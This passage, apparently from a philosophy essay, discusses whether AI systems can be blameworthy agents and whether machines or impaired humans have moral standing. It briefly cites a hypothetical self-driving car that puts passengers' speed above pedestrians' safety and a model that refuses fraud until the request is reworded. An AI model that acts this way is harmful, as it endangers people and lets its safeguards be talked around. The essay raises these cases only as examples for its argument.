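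They also disagree with McDowell about freedom. He supposes that free acts do not fall under natural law, which seems to rule out free acts by computers. Fischer doesn't want our status as agents to "hang on a thread", as it would if physicists could overturn it by discovering that the laws of nature determine everything that happens. On Fischer's account, a machine can work by calculation without that being evidence that it lacks the control needed for responsibility.

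So a machine could probably be receptive and reactive to reasons more easily than it could meet McDowell's condition. Receptivity and reactivity are also easier to test in a machine than in a person, because researchers can run the same model a thousand times and change one reason each time, whereas they can't send a buyer back to the same moment with a different price.

*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that current models already show some responsiveness to reasons, but it sets a lower standard. An agent meets it if there is at least one possible situation in which the agent would recognise a sufficient reason and act on it. Fischer and Ravizza rejected this standard as too weak for moral responsibility. The ticket buyer would meet it as long as he refused to pay $5 million, and so would a model that declined to help with a fraud but agreed when someone reworded the request.

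Keshet thinks language models fail even Fischer and Ravizza's test because statistical correlations govern their outputs. But the test depends only on how those outputs would vary as the reasons varied, so a statistical process could pass it.

Ownership is a more serious obstacle. According to Fischer and Ravizza's 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*, an agent must have gone through a process of taking responsibility, in which he comes to see himself as someone whose choices affect the world and whom others can fairly praise or blame. Fischer says that this takes more than saying certain things, so a chatbot wouldn't meet the condition just by writing that it took full responsibility for the fish. How an agent came to reason as he does also matters, because someone who was brainwashed into reasoning a certain way doesn't own that reasoning. Developers train models to produce apologies,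 and it is unclear whether this is more like raising a child or brainwashing someone.

Fischer has said that he could drop his requirement about how agents see themselves if he had to, but he would still insist that responsibility depends on an agent's history. McDowell's condition is easier for a machine to meet in this respect, because it concerns what a thinker can do, not how she acquired the ability.

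Todd and Tognazzini's own objection matters for machines whose abilities are uneven. They imagine Tony, who recognises everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them. Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. His mechanism seems responsive enough to pass the test, yet it is unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't recognise. Todd and Tognazzini suggest requiring that the agent be able to recognise the reason that actually applied. If they are right, we would have to know whether Ruth's chatbot could have recognised the danger to her fish, even if we had shown that it generally recognises harm to animals as a reason for caution.

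### What blaming a machine would achieve

People might have reason to blame machines that don't deserve it. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, consider systems that represent their surroundings, have goals and act on both. One of their examples is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians.

Altehenger and Menges doubt that blame could make a self-driving car suffer, and they see nothing good in making wrongdoers suffer. But blame has other uses. It could improve the car's driving, if engineers had built it to learn from complaints. It could start a conversation among people about how cars ought to behave. Pedestrians who blame the car stand up for their own safety and show one another what they care about. The owner might also stop relying on the car, much as an employer might take a task away from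 a careless butler. Altehenger and Menges conclude that we have some reason to blame such systems, though other reasons may outweigh it.

They point out that a protest can be worthwhile even if its target will never hear it, since people still protest against what American slaveholders did. But the slaveholders could have recognised that they were doing wrong. If the car couldn't recognise this, the pedestrians seem to be objecting to a dangerous set of priorities that somebody chose or failed to notice. They could object to a badly designed road junction and get most of the same benefits. So these benefits are a reason to complain loudly about the car, but it isn't clear that they are a reason to *blame* it.

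Blaming the car could also let its manufacturer off too easily. Altehenger and Menges accept that this is sometimes a good reason not to blame the car, but they reply that in some cases nobody else is to blame, and in others a quick response matters more. For example, if a robot waiter served white customers first, a bystander might want to show immediate solidarity with the other customers, even though the robot's designers were absent. However, she could do that without blaming the robot, by telling those customers that the restaurant was treating them disgracefully.

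*Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Delon 2024) distinguishes agents from moral agents. Children and dogs may be agents of some sort, but we hold their parents and owners responsible. This may be a useful model for dealing with a machine that isn't responsible for what it does.

Altehenger, Menges and Schulte go further, arguing that AI systems could deserve blame because their behaviour can show something like the quality of will for which we blame people. Unlike a falling branch, a self-driving car that ranks speed above lives has bad priorities. Fischer and Ravizza would still ask whether the car could have recognised the pedestrians' safety as a reason to slow down.

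Altehenger and Menges's case for blaming machines that do not deserve it also depends on their view that blame would not hurt the AI systems we have now or will have soon. Blaming an innocent person is usually unfair, partly because blame hurts. If a machine could suffer from blame, blaming it when it did not deserve it would be unfair for the same reason.

### Who can be wronged

A being has moral standing if we can wrong it. If Ruth kicks a hole in Tom's fence, she wrongs Tom but not the fence. Immanuel Kant thought that we have duties only to rational beings, and that cruelty to a dog is wrong because it dulls the sympathy we need in dealing with people. Utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer base moral standing on sentience instead, so they think cruelty to a dog is wrong because the dog suffers.

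The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard follows Kant in drawing a sharp line between rational beings and other animals, but not in his conclusion about duties. As Redaelli explains in *Artificial Intelligence and Quasi-Normativity*, her earlier work holds that other animals act on their instincts and desires without examining them, whereas a human being's impulse must survive reflection before it counts as a reason. This is very close to McDowell's view. Yet in *Fellow Creatures* (2018), Korsgaard argues that we have duties to other animals themselves. Her argument goes roughly like this:

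1. Whatever is good is good *for* someone.
2. When we pursue what is good for us, we treat it as something that matters and that others should respect.
3. Much of it, such as food and freedom from pain, is good for us because we are creatures for whom things can go well or badly, not because we are rational.
4. So we are committed to treating what is good for any such creature as something that matters.

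The woman in the field thinks other people ought to help her escape the bull, because being gored would be bad for her. It would be bad for the dog too, for much the same reason. Only the woman can have duties, since only she can ask what she ought to do, but it doesn't follow that duties can be owed only to her.

A stricter Kantian could reject step 3 and say the woman's safety matters because a rational agent has chosen it. This seems wrong because pain was bad for her before she was old enough to choose anything. Korsgaard's argument therefore lets us accept McDowell's difference in kind without concluding that other animals matter only indirectly.

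These views disagree about whether we could wrong a chatbot that could question any reason but felt nothing, and for which nothing could go well or badly. On Singer's view we could not, and Korsgaard's argument about animals would not cover it either. If moral standing rests on rationality, we could. That isn't absurd, since many people think a lie wrongs the person who believes it even if it does no harm, and we could presumably lie to this chatbot. But it is hard to see why deceiving it would matter if nothing could go badly for it.

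### People who cannot question their reasons

Basing moral standing on rationality could have the ugly consequence of denying it to some human beings. Tumulty describes a person whose impairment will always keep her from fully taking part in giving and asking for reasons. When her brother misbehaves, she can still drag their mother into the room and enjoy getting him into trouble. Her family naturally say that she wants her mother to know what he is doing.

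If they said this about an ordinary adult, McDowell would take it to describe how things are from the adult's point of view, and so to give the adult's own reason for acting. He thinks similar descriptions of a dog can be true without doing this. Tumulty argues that he has to treat the impaired girl's case like the dog's. He can't say that she perceives as an animal does with a little reason added, because he denies that human perception is animal perception with reason added. On his view, then, her family are mistaken when they feel that they share a view of the world with her.

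Tumulty tries to make this easier to accept by pointing out that the girl responds to distinctively human patterns of life, such as rivalry between siblings, even though those patterns exist only because other people can give reasons. She therefore places people like the girl inside the space of reasons, but as "permanent resident aliens" who are not fully at home there. A gradualist can say more simply that the girl has some of the abilities involved in reasoning and lacks others.

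Tumulty stresses that she is discussing minds, not what we owe to anyone. But if moral standing required the ability to question one's reasons, we would owe this girl nothing for her own sake, and hardly anyone believes that.

The usual reply is that standing depends on the kind of creature someone is. Human beings normally grow up to reason, so every human being has the standing of a rational being. Korsgaard defends a version of this reply, although her argument for duties to animals doesn't need it. She denies that a creature is just a collection of abilities. An infant is a human being at an early stage of life. An adult who cannot reason lacks something that a human way of life depends on, while a dog that cannot reason lacks nothing a dog needs.

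This explains why the girl needs help that the dog doesn't, but not why her standing should depend on what is normal for other people. If one chimpanzee learned to question its reasons as well as any adult human, we would not deny it the standing of a rational being just because other chimpanzees couldn't. If its own abilities can raise its standing above what is normal for its kind, we need to know why the girl's abilities can't lower hers.

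Appealing to kinds gives no clear answer about a machine, because a chatbot has no species and no normal course of growth. We could class it with other language models, with computers in general or with whatever its makers were trying to build. If its makers' intentions determined its kind, a failed attempt at a reasoning machine would have standing, while a machine that came to reason by accident would not. That is hard to believe, so we would have to judge each machine by its own abilities. But anyone who gave a machine standing because it could reason would need another explanation of why the girl has standing.

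Her relationships might provide one. In a footnote, Tumulty accepts that anyone who really lives a human life among people who give reasons is in the space of reasons, "whether biologically human or not". She leaves open when a non-human would count as doing so. A chatbot that someone treated as one of the family might seem a candidate, but it might well raise a doubt that Tumulty describes about a relative. She imagines a visitor who wonders whether the relative is merely parroting and the family's skilful responses make it look like conversation. Relationships also cannot be the whole basis of moral standing, because we would still owe something to a girl everyone had abandoned.

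A better explanation is that the girl's life can go well or badly for her, as the dog's can for the dog. Singer and Korsgaard can both accept this, though they develop it differently. If this is right, a crude machine that could suffer would have a moral claim on us that a brilliant reasoner without feelings might lack. Testing how well machines weigh reasons would not help us identify machines that can suffer.
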